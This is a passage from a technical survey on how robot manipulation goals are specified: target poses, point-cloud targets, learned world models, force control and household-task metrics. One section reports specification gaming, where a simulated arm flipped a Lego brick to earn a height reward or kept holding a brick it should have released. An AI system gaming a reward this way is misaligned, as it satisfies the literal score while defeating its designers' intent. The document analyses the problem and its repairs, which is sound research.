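where T_object is the object's target pose and T_grasp is the gripper's pose in the object's own axes. Suppose the gripper holds the mug by the rim on the side opposite the handle, at (−0.04, 0, 0.10) in the mug's axes. The target pose on the rack sends this point to (0.50, 0.20, 0.26), so the gripper has to end up there. An inverse kinematics program finds joint angles that put it there, and an optimiser looks for a smooth path from the current joint angles that keeps the arm clear of obstacles.

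The formula gives the wrong answer if the mug slips in the gripper. It also doesn't apply to pushing, since the same push can slide a mug, spin it or knock it over, depending on where the gripper touches it.

### An arrow for every point

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *HACMan*, trained a policy to move objects into target poses without grasping them. The policy receives the scene's point cloud, and each point xᵢ on the object carries an arrow to the place xᵢ′ where it should end up:

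Δxᵢ = xᵢ′ − xᵢ.

If the object only has to slide, all the arrows are the same. Suppose instead that a straight-sided cup, 10 cm tall and 8 cm wide, has to tip over towards the robot. The part of its bottom edge nearest the robot stays in place, so its arrow has length zero. The arrow from the rim directly above points 10 cm down and 10 cm towards the robot, and the arrow from the far bottom edge points 8 cm up and 8 cm towards the robot. The arrows therefore show how each place the robot might touch has to move.

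For every point on the object, one network proposes a push, which is a short straight movement of the gripper after contact. A second network gives each point a score Qᵢ, which estimates the total reward the robot will collect if it makes that push now and continues well afterwards:

Qᵢ ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after each push, which depend on how close the object is to its target, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot touches the point with the highest score, makes the proposed push, withdraws the gripper and takes a new image. During training, it picks points at random with probabilities proportional to exp(Qᵢ/β), so it favors high-scoring points but also explores others. A larger β makes it explore more.

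Zhou and colleagues collected target poses by dropping each simulated object into a bin and recording how it came to rest. An attempt succeeds if the object's points are on average less than 3 cm from their targets. The objects are roughly 10 cm across, so this threshold is fairly loose. A 10 cm cube in exactly the right place could be rotated about 34° from its target orientation and still pass.

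In simulation, the policy succeeded in 83% of attempts with the 32 training objects, 89% with new objects from familiar categories and 83% with objects from new categories. Success with new categories rose to 95% when the robot could make 30 pushes instead of 10. On a real arm, the same policy succeeded in 100 of 200 attempts with ten unfamiliar objects. It reached 70% of the targets that only required sliding and turning the object on the table, but 40% of those that required tipping the object or flipping it. With the two mugs in the set, it reached 9 of 14 sliding and turning targets and 3 of 26 tipping and flipping targets.

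HACMan's choice of a contact point seems to matter most. In the hardest simulated test, HACMan's success rate was 61 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, and policies that output small gripper movements at every step, without choosing a contact point, hardly ever succeeded. This doesn't show that such policies can't learn the task, because every method had the same amount of practice and some earlier systems of this kind relied on extra training stages.

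Giving the goal as arrows also helped HACMan. *Visual Dexterity*, a system for turning objects in a robot hand, instead joins the target point cloud to the observed one, so its network has to infer which points correspond. When Zhou and colleagues gave HACMan its goal in that form, it did far worse. However, arrows require matching each observed point to a target point. On the real arm, software did this matching, and some attempts failed because of wrong matches.

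Setting γ to 0 makes the policy greedy, so it selects each push only for its immediate effect. The greedy policy could handle targets that required only sliding, but it did badly when the object had to tip or turn over. It often moved the object to the right position but left it in the wrong orientation. The full policy sometimes pushed an object away from its target first, to make room for flipping it. The distance to a target is therefore a poor guide to the next action, even when it is a good measure of the final result.

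### Trying out actions in a learned model

A policy has to learn in advance how to reach its targets. A world model only learns to predict how a scene will change when the robot acts, so the same model can serve targets that nobody had in mind during training. The planner uses the target only to compare the predictions:

1. It converts the current camera images into a point cloud.
2. It samples many sequences of gripper movements.
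3. For each sequence, the model predicts where the scene's points will be after every step.
4. The planner scores each sequence by how far the predicted points are from their targets, adding penalties such as one for long paths.
5. It combines the best sequences and samples new ones around the result, usually several times.
6. The robot executes the first action, and the loop starts again from the new camera images.

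This loop is a form of model predictive control. Huang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *PointWorld*, use the cost

J = Σₖ [ (1/m) Σᵢ ‖pₖᵢ − gᵢ‖² + cₖ ],

where pₖᵢ is the predicted position of point i at step k, gᵢ is its target, m is the number of points with targets, and cₖ contains the penalties on the arm's movement. Only the points that matter for the task need targets. To open a microwave, for example, a person can mark the door and specify where its points should go, without describing the hinge.

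The planner averages the sampled sequences with weights proportional to exp(−J/β). With β = 0.05, as in PointWorld, three sequences with costs of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 receive weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. J adds up the distances at every step, so a sequence that reaches the target early has a lower cost than one that gets there late. The planner therefore gives faster sequences more weight, although the target doesn't specify timing.

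*ParticleFormer* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate model for each scene. For each real task, the robot interacted with the objects at random for 500 seconds. The model also receives a label for the material at each point, such as cloth, rope or grain, which a target cloud doesn't include.

ParticleFormer trains without correspondences, using a loss that combines the Chamfer distance and the Hausdorff distance. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point in one cloud and its nearest neighbour in the other. If 5 grains out of 100 are 10 cm from where they should be and the rest are in place, the average error is 0.5 cm, but the Hausdorff distance can be 10 cm. The Hausdorff term therefore penalises large errors in small parts of a scene, which have little effect on the average.

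The choice of distance affects what the model learns. In a simulated task where a robot lifts a cloth to gather the grains on it, a version trained on the Chamfer distance alone had a lower Chamfer error than the full model, 0.082 against 0.096. But its mean squared error, which compares each predicted point with its true counterpart, was nearly twice as high, at 0.0042 against 0.0023. The same thing happened in four of the other five simulated tasks, though usually by a smaller margin.

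The planner minimises the same mixture of distances. Using ParticleFormer, real robot arms pushed a box, gathered grains in a cloth and swept grains with a rope held between two arms, each time towards a target that was not in the training data. The objects ended closer to the targets than they did with the other models, though over only three trials.

PointWorld is a single, much larger model trained on about 500 hours of real and simulated robot recordings. It takes the gripper's planned movement as a set of moving points, so it can learn from robots with different bodies. From one image with depth, it predicts how every visible point in the scene will move over the next second.

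Huang, Chao and colleagues tested the planner on eight real-world tasks, with ten starting arrangements each and no demonstrations or further training. The tasks included pushing a book, folding a scarf, closing a drawer and sweeping with a broom. In tasks with a cloth or tool, the arm started out holding it. A person marked the object on a screen and set the target positions. The planner then sampled 256 sequences in each of 20 rounds, looking three seconds ahead, and usually finished in a few seconds. Its cost function included a term that drew the gripper towards the object. The robot carried out each plan without taking another image, so these tests omitted the last step of the loop.

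Skipping that step is risky when the predictions are imprecise. On real recordings, PointWorld's predictions for moving points were off by about 3 cm on average, compared with 0.9 cm in simulation. Huang, Chao and colleagues note that even large movements shift points by only a few centimetres in one second, so 3 cm is a considerable error. Noise in the recordings' labels may account for part of it. An error of this size would probably not matter much for sweeping with a broom, but it could easily make the mug's handle miss the peg.

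### Motion targets from generated video

A target can also be a whole movement. In Dharmarajan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dream2Flow*, and in Li and colleagues' NovaFlow, a video generator receives a photograph of the scene and an instruction, and produces a short clip of the task being done. The clip is flat, so software estimates the depth of every frame. These estimates can be wrong in scale, and both systems correct them by comparing the first frame with the robot's own depth measurement. Dream2Flow, for example, finds two numbers s and b that make

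Z = sZ̃ + b

fit the measured depth, where Z̃ is the estimate, and applies them to the whole clip. Tracking software then follows points on the object from frame to frame. The result is the object's 3D motion, a target cloud for every frame with the correspondence already known.

For a rigid object, NovaFlow fits a rotation and shift to each frame, using the same SVD method that TAX-Pose uses for its single placement. Its clips have 41 frames, so this gives 41 poses, which it converts into gripper poses with the grasp formula above. For a cloth or rope, it uses each frame's points as the target for one step of the planning loop.

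The clips can show human hands, because the robot only has to reproduce the object's motion. Dharmarajan and colleagues leave the robot out of the photograph and instruction they give the video model, because they found that current models produce less plausible object motions when a robot moves the object than when a person does.

Dream2Flow failed in 20 of 60 trials on a real arm, which included putting bread in a bowl, opening a toaster oven and covering a bowl with a scarf. Sixteen of the failures came from errors in the target. Twelve of these began in the generated videos, and in half of those an object changed shape implausibly or a new object appeared. The other four were tracking failures, for example when an object turned too far or left the picture. In the remaining four failed trials, the target was usable, but the robot gripped the scarf in the wrong place or didn't move it far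 enough. To reduce target errors, NovaFlow generates several clips and has a vision-language model choose the most plausible motion.

In a simulated test, the robot had to push a T-shaped block to within 2 cm and 15° of a goal pose. Words alone were not precise enough for this task, so Dharmarajan and colleagues also gave the video generator a picture of the block in its final place.

### What intermediate targets add

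Suppose a robot has to push a box to a place behind a heavy pot. To get round the pot, the box first has to move away from its target. A planner that tries to reduce the distance to the target but looks only a short way ahead may reject every such detour and leave the box pressed against the pot. If the robot has a sequence of targets that leads round the pot, each push can bring the box closer to the next one. For the mug, a sequence could show the handle lining up with the peg before it slides on. In kPAM, engineers had to specify this alignment by hand as a separate approach pose.

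Li and colleagues mention a second potential advantage, which comes from the correspondence between frames. If a mug has to turn 180° in place, small turns hardly change the Chamfer distance, because the handle is still far from its target and its points are nearest to the round body. The planner therefore gets little signal about whether turning helps. With known correspondences, any turn immediately reduces the total distance.

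A sequence also restricts the robot more. There may be an easier way round the pot than the one in the video, but a planner that follows the video closely will reject it. The robot needs a rule for which frame to aim at, since it won't move at exactly the speed of the video. Dream2Flow can either spread the frames evenly over the plan or pick the frame that best matches the object's current position.

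The matching rule also provides a reward for training policies in simulation. In a door-opening task, Dharmarajan and colleagues reward the robot for

t*/t_end,

where t* is the number of the frame closest to the door's current state and t_end is the last frame in which the door moves. A second term rewards bringing the gripper near the door. Arms, humanoids and a four-legged robot learned different ways of producing the same door movement, because the reward doesn't prescribe how to move the body.

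This reward suits a task like opening a door, but it can fail when the robot has to open a drawer and close it again. The closed drawer matches both the first and last frames, so a program that chose the last frame would give the robot the full reward for doing nothing. Allowing the frame number to advance only gradually would prevent this.

### When a robot exploits the score

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress (reward shaping). At each step, the arm received 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above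 the table and 1 for a finished stack. In the fullest version, it could also receive up to 0.5 for bringing the held brick closer to the second one.

Several earlier versions of these rewards led to unintended behavior. In one, the arm kept holding the brick, because letting go would have lost it the reward for grasping before it received the one for stacking. In another, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues explain that the program measured the brick's height at the wrong reference point.

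DeepMind (2020) later used the flipped brick as an example of specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective without achieving what the designer wanted. In the comments on Krakovna's copy of the post, *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, one of its authors clarified that the reward was a fixed amount for getting the brick's bottom face above 3 cm, so raising it further gained nothing. This face is at height 0 when the brick stands normally on the table, and turning the brick upside down apparently raised it enough to earn the reward.

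Measuring the height of the brick's centre would have removed the benefit of flipping it, since the centre is about equally high either way up. But the robot could still raise the centre of a long brick by standing it on end. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point would be safer, because it is 0 whenever any part of the brick touches the table.

These changes only repair the reward for lifting. For the finished stack, Krakovna says that besides the height of the red brick's bottom face, the reward should require its top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. A target pose relative to the blue brick covers all three requirements if the score measures orientation as well as position. A target cloud scored by corresponding points would work too. The Chamfer distance would be less reliable, because a plain block looks the same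 upside down and a Lego brick's studs make up only a small part of its surface.

With the final set of rewards, Popov and colleagues' arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The arm could also learn from the reward for stacking alone, without the intermediate rewards, if practice attempts started from random points along successful attempts, because many of them then began close to a finished stack.

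HACMan's greedy version had a milder form of the same problem. It earned reward by correcting the object's position and then got stuck, but an object in the wrong orientation still failed the test. World models add another possible source of error, because the planner scores predicted outcomes rather than real ones. Huang, Chao and colleagues report that a version of PointWorld trained only in simulation often predicted that parts of a cluttered background would move along with the target object. A version trained only on real recordings often predicted that an object would stay still even when the gripper touched it.

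Searching through many plans can amplify such errors. Suppose 256 plans are equally good, but the model's estimate of each final distance has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The plan that looks best will then look nearly 3 cm better than it is, because the planner selects the plan with the most favorable error. Averaging the best plans reduces this effect, but not an error that all the predictions share. A new camera image after each action can help the planner detect both kinds of error before the robot has carried out the whole plan.

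## What does a target pose say about contact forces?

Neither a target pose nor a target point cloud specifies contact force. For example, a sponge lying on a table has almost the same pose as a sponge that a robot presses against the table, but only the pressed sponge cleans the table.

### Why a blocked direction needs a force

The basic explanation for this gap comes from *Compliance and Force Control for Computer-Controlled Manipulators* (Mason, 1981), which models a task as an ideal surface plus the behavior the programmer wants from the robot touching it. *Hybrid Position/Force Control of Manipulators* (Raibert and Craig, 1981) summarises the idea this way: the contact imposes natural constraints, and the programmer's own choices, called artificial constraints, have to fit around them. A hand touching a rigid table can't move down through it and, if the table is frictionless, can't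 push sideways against it. The programmer can choose how the hand slides and how hard it presses down, but not how far down it goes.

A flat sponge on a table can slide in two directions and turn about the vertical axis. The table prevents it from moving down or tipping about either horizontal axis. So the table already determines three of the six numbers in the sponge's target pose, its height and two tilts. A complete command for wiping would replace these three numbers with a downward force and two torques, and the torques would be zero if the sponge should press evenly.

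Asada derives this division from mechanical work, which is force times the distance moved, in *Force and Compliance Controls*, a chapter of an MIT robotics text. Pressing on a rigid table moves nothing and does no work, so the force can have any value without changing the position. Real tables give slightly. At the surface stiffness that Raibert and Craig call typical, a million newtons per metre, a force of 5 N makes a dent of 0.005 mm and 50 N makes one of 0.05 mm, a difference that a depth camera would hardly detect.

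Raibert and Craig built a controller based on this division. It uses a list with a 1 for each direction in which it controls force and a 0 for each in which it controls position. For the sponge, the list is (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0), where the first three entries are for shifts along x, y and z and the last three are for turns about the same axes. One feedback loop corrects the position errors, another corrects the force errors, and every motor contributes to both.

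The list can change during a task. Nothing blocks a plug on its way to a socket, so all six entries are 0. Once the tip is inside, the socket's walls stop the plug from shifting sideways or turning, so it can only move in or out. When it reaches the bottom, it can't move further in. The socket therefore already fixes all six numbers in the seated plug's target pose, and the pose doesn't include the force that pushes the plug all the way in.

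### A target below the table top

Many robots control force indirectly, through impedance control. The controller makes the gripper behave as if a damped spring connected it to its target. When the gripper is at rest, the spring's force is

F = k(x* − x),

where x* is the target position, x is the actual position and k is the stiffness, in newtons per metre. If the target is 1 cm below the table top, the gripper stops at the surface and the spring stays stretched by 1 cm. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, the robot presses with 5 N. With 5,000 N/m, it presses with 50 N. The sponge ends up in the same place both times.

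A target pose can therefore encode a force, but only together with a stiffness. A robot can also produce 5 N with a target 1 mm below the surface and a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, but the force is then much more sensitive to errors in the robot's estimate of the table's height. If the estimate is 1 mm too high, the robot doesn't press at all, and if it is 1 mm too low, the robot presses with 10 N. With the softer spring and the deeper target, the same errors would keep the force between 4.5 and 5.5 N.

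A target inside the table is called a virtual target because the robot is not supposed to reach it. If the target is 1 cm below the surface, a robot that presses with exactly the right force is still 1 cm away from it, so distance to the target can't be used to score the robot.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Compliance Policy*, trained a policy that outputs both kinds of target for each arm, a reference pose where the gripper should be and a virtual target, along with a stiffness. The stiffness applies along the line from the reference pose to the virtual target, which is roughly the direction of the contact force. In the other directions the arm stays stiff, so it follows its path accurately. The policy learned from people who guided the arm by hand while a sensor recorded the forces.

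Hou and colleagues compared their full policy with two policies that output only target positions, one for a stiff arm and one for an arm with a stiffness of 500 N/m in every direction. In the first task, the robot had to flip up an object by pushing it against a fixture with one finger. An attempt succeeded if the object turned by more than 70°. The full policy succeeded in 96 of 100 tests, the soft arm in 23 and the stiff arm in 14. Force can therefore matter a great deal even when the goal is purely geometric.

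In the second task, the robot had to wipe pen marks off a vase. The full policy succeeded in 15 of 16 tests. The soft arm succeeded in only 7, because friction dragged its sponge off course, and the stiff arm broke its tool in its fourth test. Both simpler policies also received force readings, so they probably did worse because of limits on what they could command. A geometric goal couldn't have described success in this task, because a clean vase has the same pose and shape as a marked one.

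### How a millimetre of error jams a peg

A target pose can describe the result of pushing a peg into a hole, but small position errors produce forces that can stop the peg. Whitney (2004) divides an insertion into phases in the lecture notes *Rigid Part Mating*. The peg slides down the bevelled rim of the hole (the chamfer), touches one wall, and may then touch two opposite walls at once. The two main failures, wedging and jamming, happen during this two-point contact.

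In wedging, friction at the two contact points squeezes the peg so firmly that no amount of pushing will move it. This can happen if

θ > c/μ,

where θ is the peg's tilt in radians, μ is the coefficient of friction, and c is the gap between peg and hole divided by the hole's diameter. For a hole 10 mm across with a gap of 0.02 mm and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the limit is about 0.4°.

In jamming, the robot pushes in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot grips a 1 cm peg 4 cm above the tip, with a sideways stiffness of 5,000 N/m, and estimates the hole's position 1 mm too far left. The chamfer guides the tip into the hole, but the controller keeps pulling the peg left with about 5 N. The peg acts as a lever, so when the tip is 4 mm deep, the walls push back with about 50 N at the rim and 45 N at the tip. This causes nearly 30 N of friction, which a downward push of 20 N can't overcome.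 With the tip 20 mm deep, the friction would be less than 5 N, so the risk of jamming is greatest at the start of insertion.

An error of 1 mm is realistic because TAX-DPD's better connector placements are off by about that much on average. With a sideways stiffness of 500 N/m, the same error causes only about 3 N of friction at 4 mm. This robot therefore doesn't jam, although the stiffer robot does when aiming at the same slightly wrong pose.

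Whitney advises expecting errors in such fine motions and making the assembly work anyway. One solution is the remote centre compliance, a passive spring mounting that acts as if it held the peg near its tip. A sideways force then shifts the peg without tilting it. In his data, hardly any insertion force remains after the peg crosses the chamfer.

*ContactDP* (Xing, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite to plug in electrical connectors, using a controller that is stiff sideways and soft in the direction of insertion. With a fixed target, the sideways stiffness would make jamming more likely, but the policy keeps adjusting the target using camera images, touch and force readings.

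### A seated plug may not be latched

The right final pose may not be enough if the parts have to lock together. *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies* (2025) describes how a part in a snap-fit bends, snaps over an edge and locks, with the snap briefly changing the contact force. If the latch closes in the last half millimetre of travel, a plug that stops just before that point passes a test with a 1 mm tolerance but comes out when pulled.

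The same problem arises with Lego bricks. *BrickSim* (2026), a simulator for interlocking bricks, connects two bricks only if they are aligned and the force pressing them together exceeds a threshold, because real bricks need a push to engage. The target pose relative to the blue brick would rule out the flipped brick in Popov and colleagues' experiment, but a brick could still match that pose while resting on the studs without gripping them.

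*FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines a nut as threaded onto a bolt if a straight upward movement can't lift it off. In simulation, they found that lowering the nut by a quarter of a thread was enough, which is half a millimetre on a standard M16 bolt. A real robot can't reliably measure such a small difference, but it can pull on the nut, and Noseworthy and colleagues note that their training reward can encourage this check.

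### What force readings add to a target pose

The FORGE policy receives an estimated pose for the fixed part, such as the bolt, along with the measured contact force and a maximum allowed force F_max. Its training in simulation rewards it for bringing the held part close to its target and subtracts

β max(0, ‖F‖ − F_max),

where β sets the size of the penalty. The policy also learns to predict when the task is complete, so that the robot can stop.

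Noseworthy and colleagues tested it on a real arm, with errors of up to 5 mm in the estimated position of the fixed part. They also trained a version without force readings. The table shows the success rates, each over 45 trials, and how often the task was complete when the robot stopped early.

| Task | Success with force | Success without | Correct stops with force | Correct stops without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
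| Inserting a peg | 84% | 82% | 100% | 59% |
| Meshing a gear | 98% | 93% | 95% | 60% |
| Threading a nut | 69% | 40% | 74% | 33% |

Force readings made a clear difference to success only for the nut. For the peg and the gear, they mainly helped the robot detect that it had finished. When the robot stopped early without them, the part was not yet in place about two times in five. The peg had half a millimetre of clearance, which is fairly generous.

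In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested holes with a gap of only 0.02 mm. They trained one set of policies on the target pose alone and another on the target pose plus the force at the fingertips, then ran each on a real arm without further training. Each figure is the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Hole shape | Pose and force | Pose only |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 20 | 15 |
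| Hexagon | 20 | 10 |
| Triangle | 17 | 14 |
| L-shape | 18 | 6 |

The robot succeeded in 75 of 80 trials with force readings and in 45 without them. Ma and colleagues then shifted the hexagonal hole's reported position by up to 3 mm. The policy with force readings succeeded in 38 of 45 trials, with an average peak force of 2.65 N, and the pose-only policy succeeded in 31, with 3.08 N. The pose-only policy did better when the hole position was deliberately wrong (69%) than when it was not (50%). The two tests may have differed in other ways, such as the starting positions, or bad luck may have lowered the success rate in the smaller test, so the exact advantage of using force readings is uncertain.

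A simulated test suggests that force readings help when the reported target position is wrong. The reported position of an L-shaped hole was off by 2 mm in each of two directions. On average, the policy with force readings moved the peg 5.0 mm closer to the true centre, while the pose-only policy moved it 2.0 mm closer and sometimes still moved it toward the wrong position.

Force readings are not always necessary. Ma and colleagues list *AutoMate* (2024) as a system that uses only poses and part shapes, and one AutoMate policy can perform 20 different assemblies on a real robot.

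People also have trouble inserting parts by sight alone. In *PACE* (2026), an operator demonstrated insertions using a device that could reproduce the contact forces. With this feedback switched off, fewer than 30% of demonstrations succeeded for a key, a three-pin plug, a USB plug and an Ethernet plug. The pins of the three-pin plug disappear from view late in the insertion, so the operator has to align them by feel. For a two-pin plug, the average peak force was 16.7 N without feedback and 10.0 N with it.

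### Is force the controller's business?

Someone who favors geometric goals could reply that force is only a means, so the goal can specify where the object should end up and leave the controller to work out how hard to push. In Ma and colleagues' system, for example, the robot uses force readings only to reach the target. The reward depends on alignment and depth, with penalties for large or abrupt movements, and has no term for force.

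*Admittance Matrix Design for Force Guided Assembly* goes further and proposes choosing the robot's response to contact so that the force from any possible misalignment moves the part closer to its correct position. The goal can then remain a pose. Similarly, in Asada's example of opening a door, a hand that is stiff along the doorknob's path but soft towards and away from the hinge can follow the knob without being given the exact arc.

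A target pose doesn't need to specify contact forces when a person would be equally happy with any force that leads to the right pose. Free placement is the clearest case. After the robot lets go of a 350 g mug on the rack, gravity presses the mug against the peg with about 3.4 N, whatever the controller did before.

A snap-fit buckle is a less clear case. The one in Noseworthy and colleagues' experiment needs a push of 15 N, which its target pose doesn't specify, so the robot found a sufficient force by trial and error. It started with a force limit of 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt in which it didn't detect success. The buckle closed in all 10 trials, usually on the third attempt, but the robot detected this in only 8. Leaving the force out of the goal works here because the robot can usually detect that the buckle has closed and can safely try again.

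A single force limit suits the whole task poorly because the buckle needs gentle handling until it is aligned and then a hard push. *Contact Harness* (2026), in which a vision-language model plugs in connectors, sets a different limit for each stage. The robot may press with up to 10 N while it searches for the opening and up to 20 N while it aligns the plug, or 25 N for larger plugs. Someone still had to specify these limits, but in a written prompt rather than in the target pose.

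The reply fails when a person would reject some outcomes even though the pose is right. The goal set then has to include a condition on force. Following Mason's division, the goal could specify a target position in each direction the object can move and a target force in each direction it can't.

When a robot tightens a screw, for example, turning it further after the head touches the surface barely moves the screw but clamps the parts much harder. Suppose the thread advances 1 mm per turn and the joint has a stiffness of 100 N per thousandth of a millimetre. Another 10° of turning then advances the screw by 0.028 mm and adds about 2,800 N of clamping force. Just as a target below the table top encodes a pressing force, a target angle could encode the clamping force, but only if the robot knows the joint's stiffness and the angle at which the head made contact.

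In tasks that require pressing, how long the robot presses can also matter. If a robot has to glue the mug's broken-off handle back on, the handle is in its target pose as soon as it touches the mug. A robot with only a geometric goal could let go then, although the glue needs steady pressure until it sets.

Sealing a jar with a rubber ring is a partial exception, because the ring is soft enough that the force can be estimated from the lid's position. If the ring's stiffness is 50 N per millimetre and the seal needs 100 N, the lid should end up 2 mm below the point of first contact, and an error of 0.1 mm changes the force by only 5 N. But this target is correct only for that stiffness. If an old ring has lost half its stiffness, the lid presses with 50 N at the same pose and the jar may leak.

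## Can a robot reach the target and still do damage?

A robot can also use too much force and still leave the mug exactly in its target pose. Suppose the mug belongs upright on a stone worktop and the robot lets go of it 15 cm too high. The mug falls for 0.17 s and lands at

v = √(2gh) = √(2 × 9.81 × 0.15) ≈ 1.7 m/s,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the fall. A 350 g mug then has about 0.5 J of energy to lose. If the mug and the stone together give by 0.1 mm, the average force during the impact is about 5,000 N. On a folded towel that gives by 5 mm, it would be about 100 N. If the robot instead lowers the mug onto the stone at 5 cm/s, the force stays below 10 N.

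The mug ends up in the same place on the stone whether the robot drops it or lowers it, so it passes a position test. With a tolerance of 15 cm, it is already close enough to its target when the robot lets go.

### A condition for any credit

Batra and colleagues argue that a robot should not count as successful if it puts the target objects in the right places but makes a mess of the rest of the scene or breaks something, because a useful robot has to understand which things to leave alone. They therefore propose a "do no harm" test, a single yes-or-no condition that the robot must meet to score above zero.

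In its simple form, the test checks that every object outside the task is still where it was. For example, it could require a minimum IoU between each object's starting and final poses. With a threshold of 0.5, a box could move by a third of its width and still count as undisturbed. A designer can set a different threshold for each object, since it may not matter if the robot nudges a cushion.

Batra and colleagues suggest that, besides poses, the richer form could include limits on the maximum acceleration or force that objects experience in the simulator. They leave the details to the task designer, who has to decide what counts as harm.

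The test is much stricter than the rest of their scoring. A robot that misplaces one target object in ten still scores 90%, but if it also shifts a vase beyond its threshold, it scores 0. A zero makes sense if the vase stands for something the person would never accept losing, but less so if the vase has only moved 4 cm along a shelf.

The simple form also checks only the objects that are not part of the task. A robot could chip the mug it was supposed to hang up and still pass, as long as the glasses next to the rack haven't moved.

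### What the final state can't show

Many kinds of harm, such as a chip in a mug's glaze, leave every object's final pose unchanged. If the robot tips a full mug on its way to the table and then levels it again, the mug still reaches its target, but the coffee has spilled on the floor. If the robot knocks a glass over and stands it up again, a comparison of the first and last states may find no change.

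Cracks and spills persist, so a more detailed description of the final state could include them. The AI2-THOR benchmark already checks for broken objects. But someone has to anticipate each kind of damage, and the simulator has to model it.

If a robot knocks over a glass and stands it up again, the final state may be the same as if the robot had never touched it, so only a record of the whole episode can reveal what happened. Someone still has to judge whether the recorded events were acceptable. Most people wouldn't mind if a robot moved a chair to get past and then put it back, but they would probably mind if it dropped their phone in the sink and then returned it to the shelf.

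### Force limits in simulated homes

In the Habitat 2.0 household tasks, an episode fails if the contact force accumulated over the episode on the robot's arm and body exceeds a threshold. Szot and colleagues say this limit prevents damage to the robot and its environment.

Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, trained a separate policy for each skill these tasks require, such as picking up and placing. If Fₜ is the collision force at step t, an attempt to place an object fails as soon as

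F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₜ > 7,500 N.

The limit for picking up an object is 5,000 N. An attempt lasts at most 200 steps, so a robot can collide with something at every step of a placement, with an average force of 37.5 N, and still not fail.

While the robot learns to place objects, it also loses min(0.001 Fₜ, 0.2) in reward at each step, compared with the 2.5 it earns for completing the placement. Because the penalty is capped at 0.2 per step, a short, hard knock reduces the reward only slightly. One step at 2,000 N reduces it by 0.2, whereas ten steps at 200 N reduce it by 2.0, although both add 2,000 N to the accumulated force.

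Gu and colleagues also limit how the robot carries out a task. Placing fails if the robot lets go of the object more than 15 cm from its goal. Opening a drawer fails if the drawer moves 10 cm or more in a single step, which they consider too fast.

These rules all apply to individual skills. To score a complete task, such as tidying a room, Gu and colleagues check what the robot is holding, whether each object is within 15 cm of its goal, and whether doors and drawers are open or closed. None of these conditions involves force. The researchers acknowledge that an object can count as placed and then fall off the table, which can make the next stage fail. If the last object falls after it is placed, the score apparently doesn't change, because no stage follows.

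### How often the robot dropped things

*ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) rebuilds the same household tasks in a faster simulator where the robot has to grip objects physically. It uses the same force limits as Gu and colleagues for picking up and placing objects, and sets a limit of 10,000 N for opening and closing doors and drawers.

During a placement, their software also records when the object enters or leaves the region within 15 cm of its goal, when the gripper releases it, and when the accumulated force exceeds the limit. It then assigns the episode to one category based on which events occurred and in what order.

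The table shows results from about 1,000 placement episodes for each of two tasks, in apartments from the training set. In TidyHouse, the robot moves objects between open surfaces such as tables and counters. In SetTable, it puts a bowl and an apple on a table. Each type of object had its own policy, trained by trial and error.

| What happened | TidyHouse | SetTable |
|---|---|---|
| Released within 15 cm of the goal, stayed there | 26.8% | 25.2% |
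| Dropped from further away, landed near the goal, stayed there | 25.3% | 34.2% |
| Left the goal region at least once, but ended up there | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| Succeeded, then the object left the goal region | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Succeeded, then exceeded the force limit | 9.8% | 4.3% |
| Exceeded the force limit without succeeding | 22.8% | 17.6% |
| Released within 15 cm, then rolled or fell away | 2.7% | 2.6% |
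| Dropped near the goal, then rolled or fell away | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Other failures | 5.6% | 3.7% |

The usual measure of success counts every episode that met the success conditions at least once, which gives a rate of 65.8% for TidyHouse placements. Only about two in five of these successes were straightforward placements, and nearly as many were drops. In a third of all episodes, the robot exceeded the force limit at some point.

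Some of the excess force may not matter in a complete task. The simulator keeps an episode running after the robot has succeeded, but in a complete task the next skill would start immediately, so collisions that happened only after success might not occur.

The drops are harder to dismiss, because they would count as failures under Gu and colleagues' rules, reducing the TidyHouse success rate from 65.8% to about 40%. A robot trained under those rules would probably drop fewer objects, though, so the comparison only shows how much the choice of rule matters. ManiSkill-HAB doesn't simulate breaking, so the bowl in SetTable never breaks when it falls. The robot dropped it into the goal region in 29.5% of episodes and released it within 15 cm in 33.3%.

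A release within 15 cm of the target is not always gentle. If the robot lets go of an object 14 cm directly above its target, the object lands at 1.66 m/s and the software labels it "placed". If the robot lets go at 16 cm, the object lands at 1.77 m/s and the software labels it "dropped". The software therefore gives different labels to two nearly identical falls, and it gives the 14 cm fall the same label as a careful placement.

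In 6.2% of TidyHouse pickups, the robot dropped the object and then picked it up again without exceeding the force limit. For the bowl in SetTable, this happened in 10.5% of episodes. A test of the final state can't distinguish these episodes from clean pickups, because the object ends up in the gripper either way.

### Does a summed force measure harm?

A limit on accumulated force helps stop a robot that keeps pushing against a wall or a cupboard. But accumulated force is a poor measure of harm to fragile objects, because it is the total force on the robot over time.

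After the robot lets go of the mug, the mug's impact with the worktop exerts no force on the robot, so the 5,000 N in the opening example would add nothing to the total. Every episode that ManiSkill-HAB labels a successful drop stayed within the force limit.

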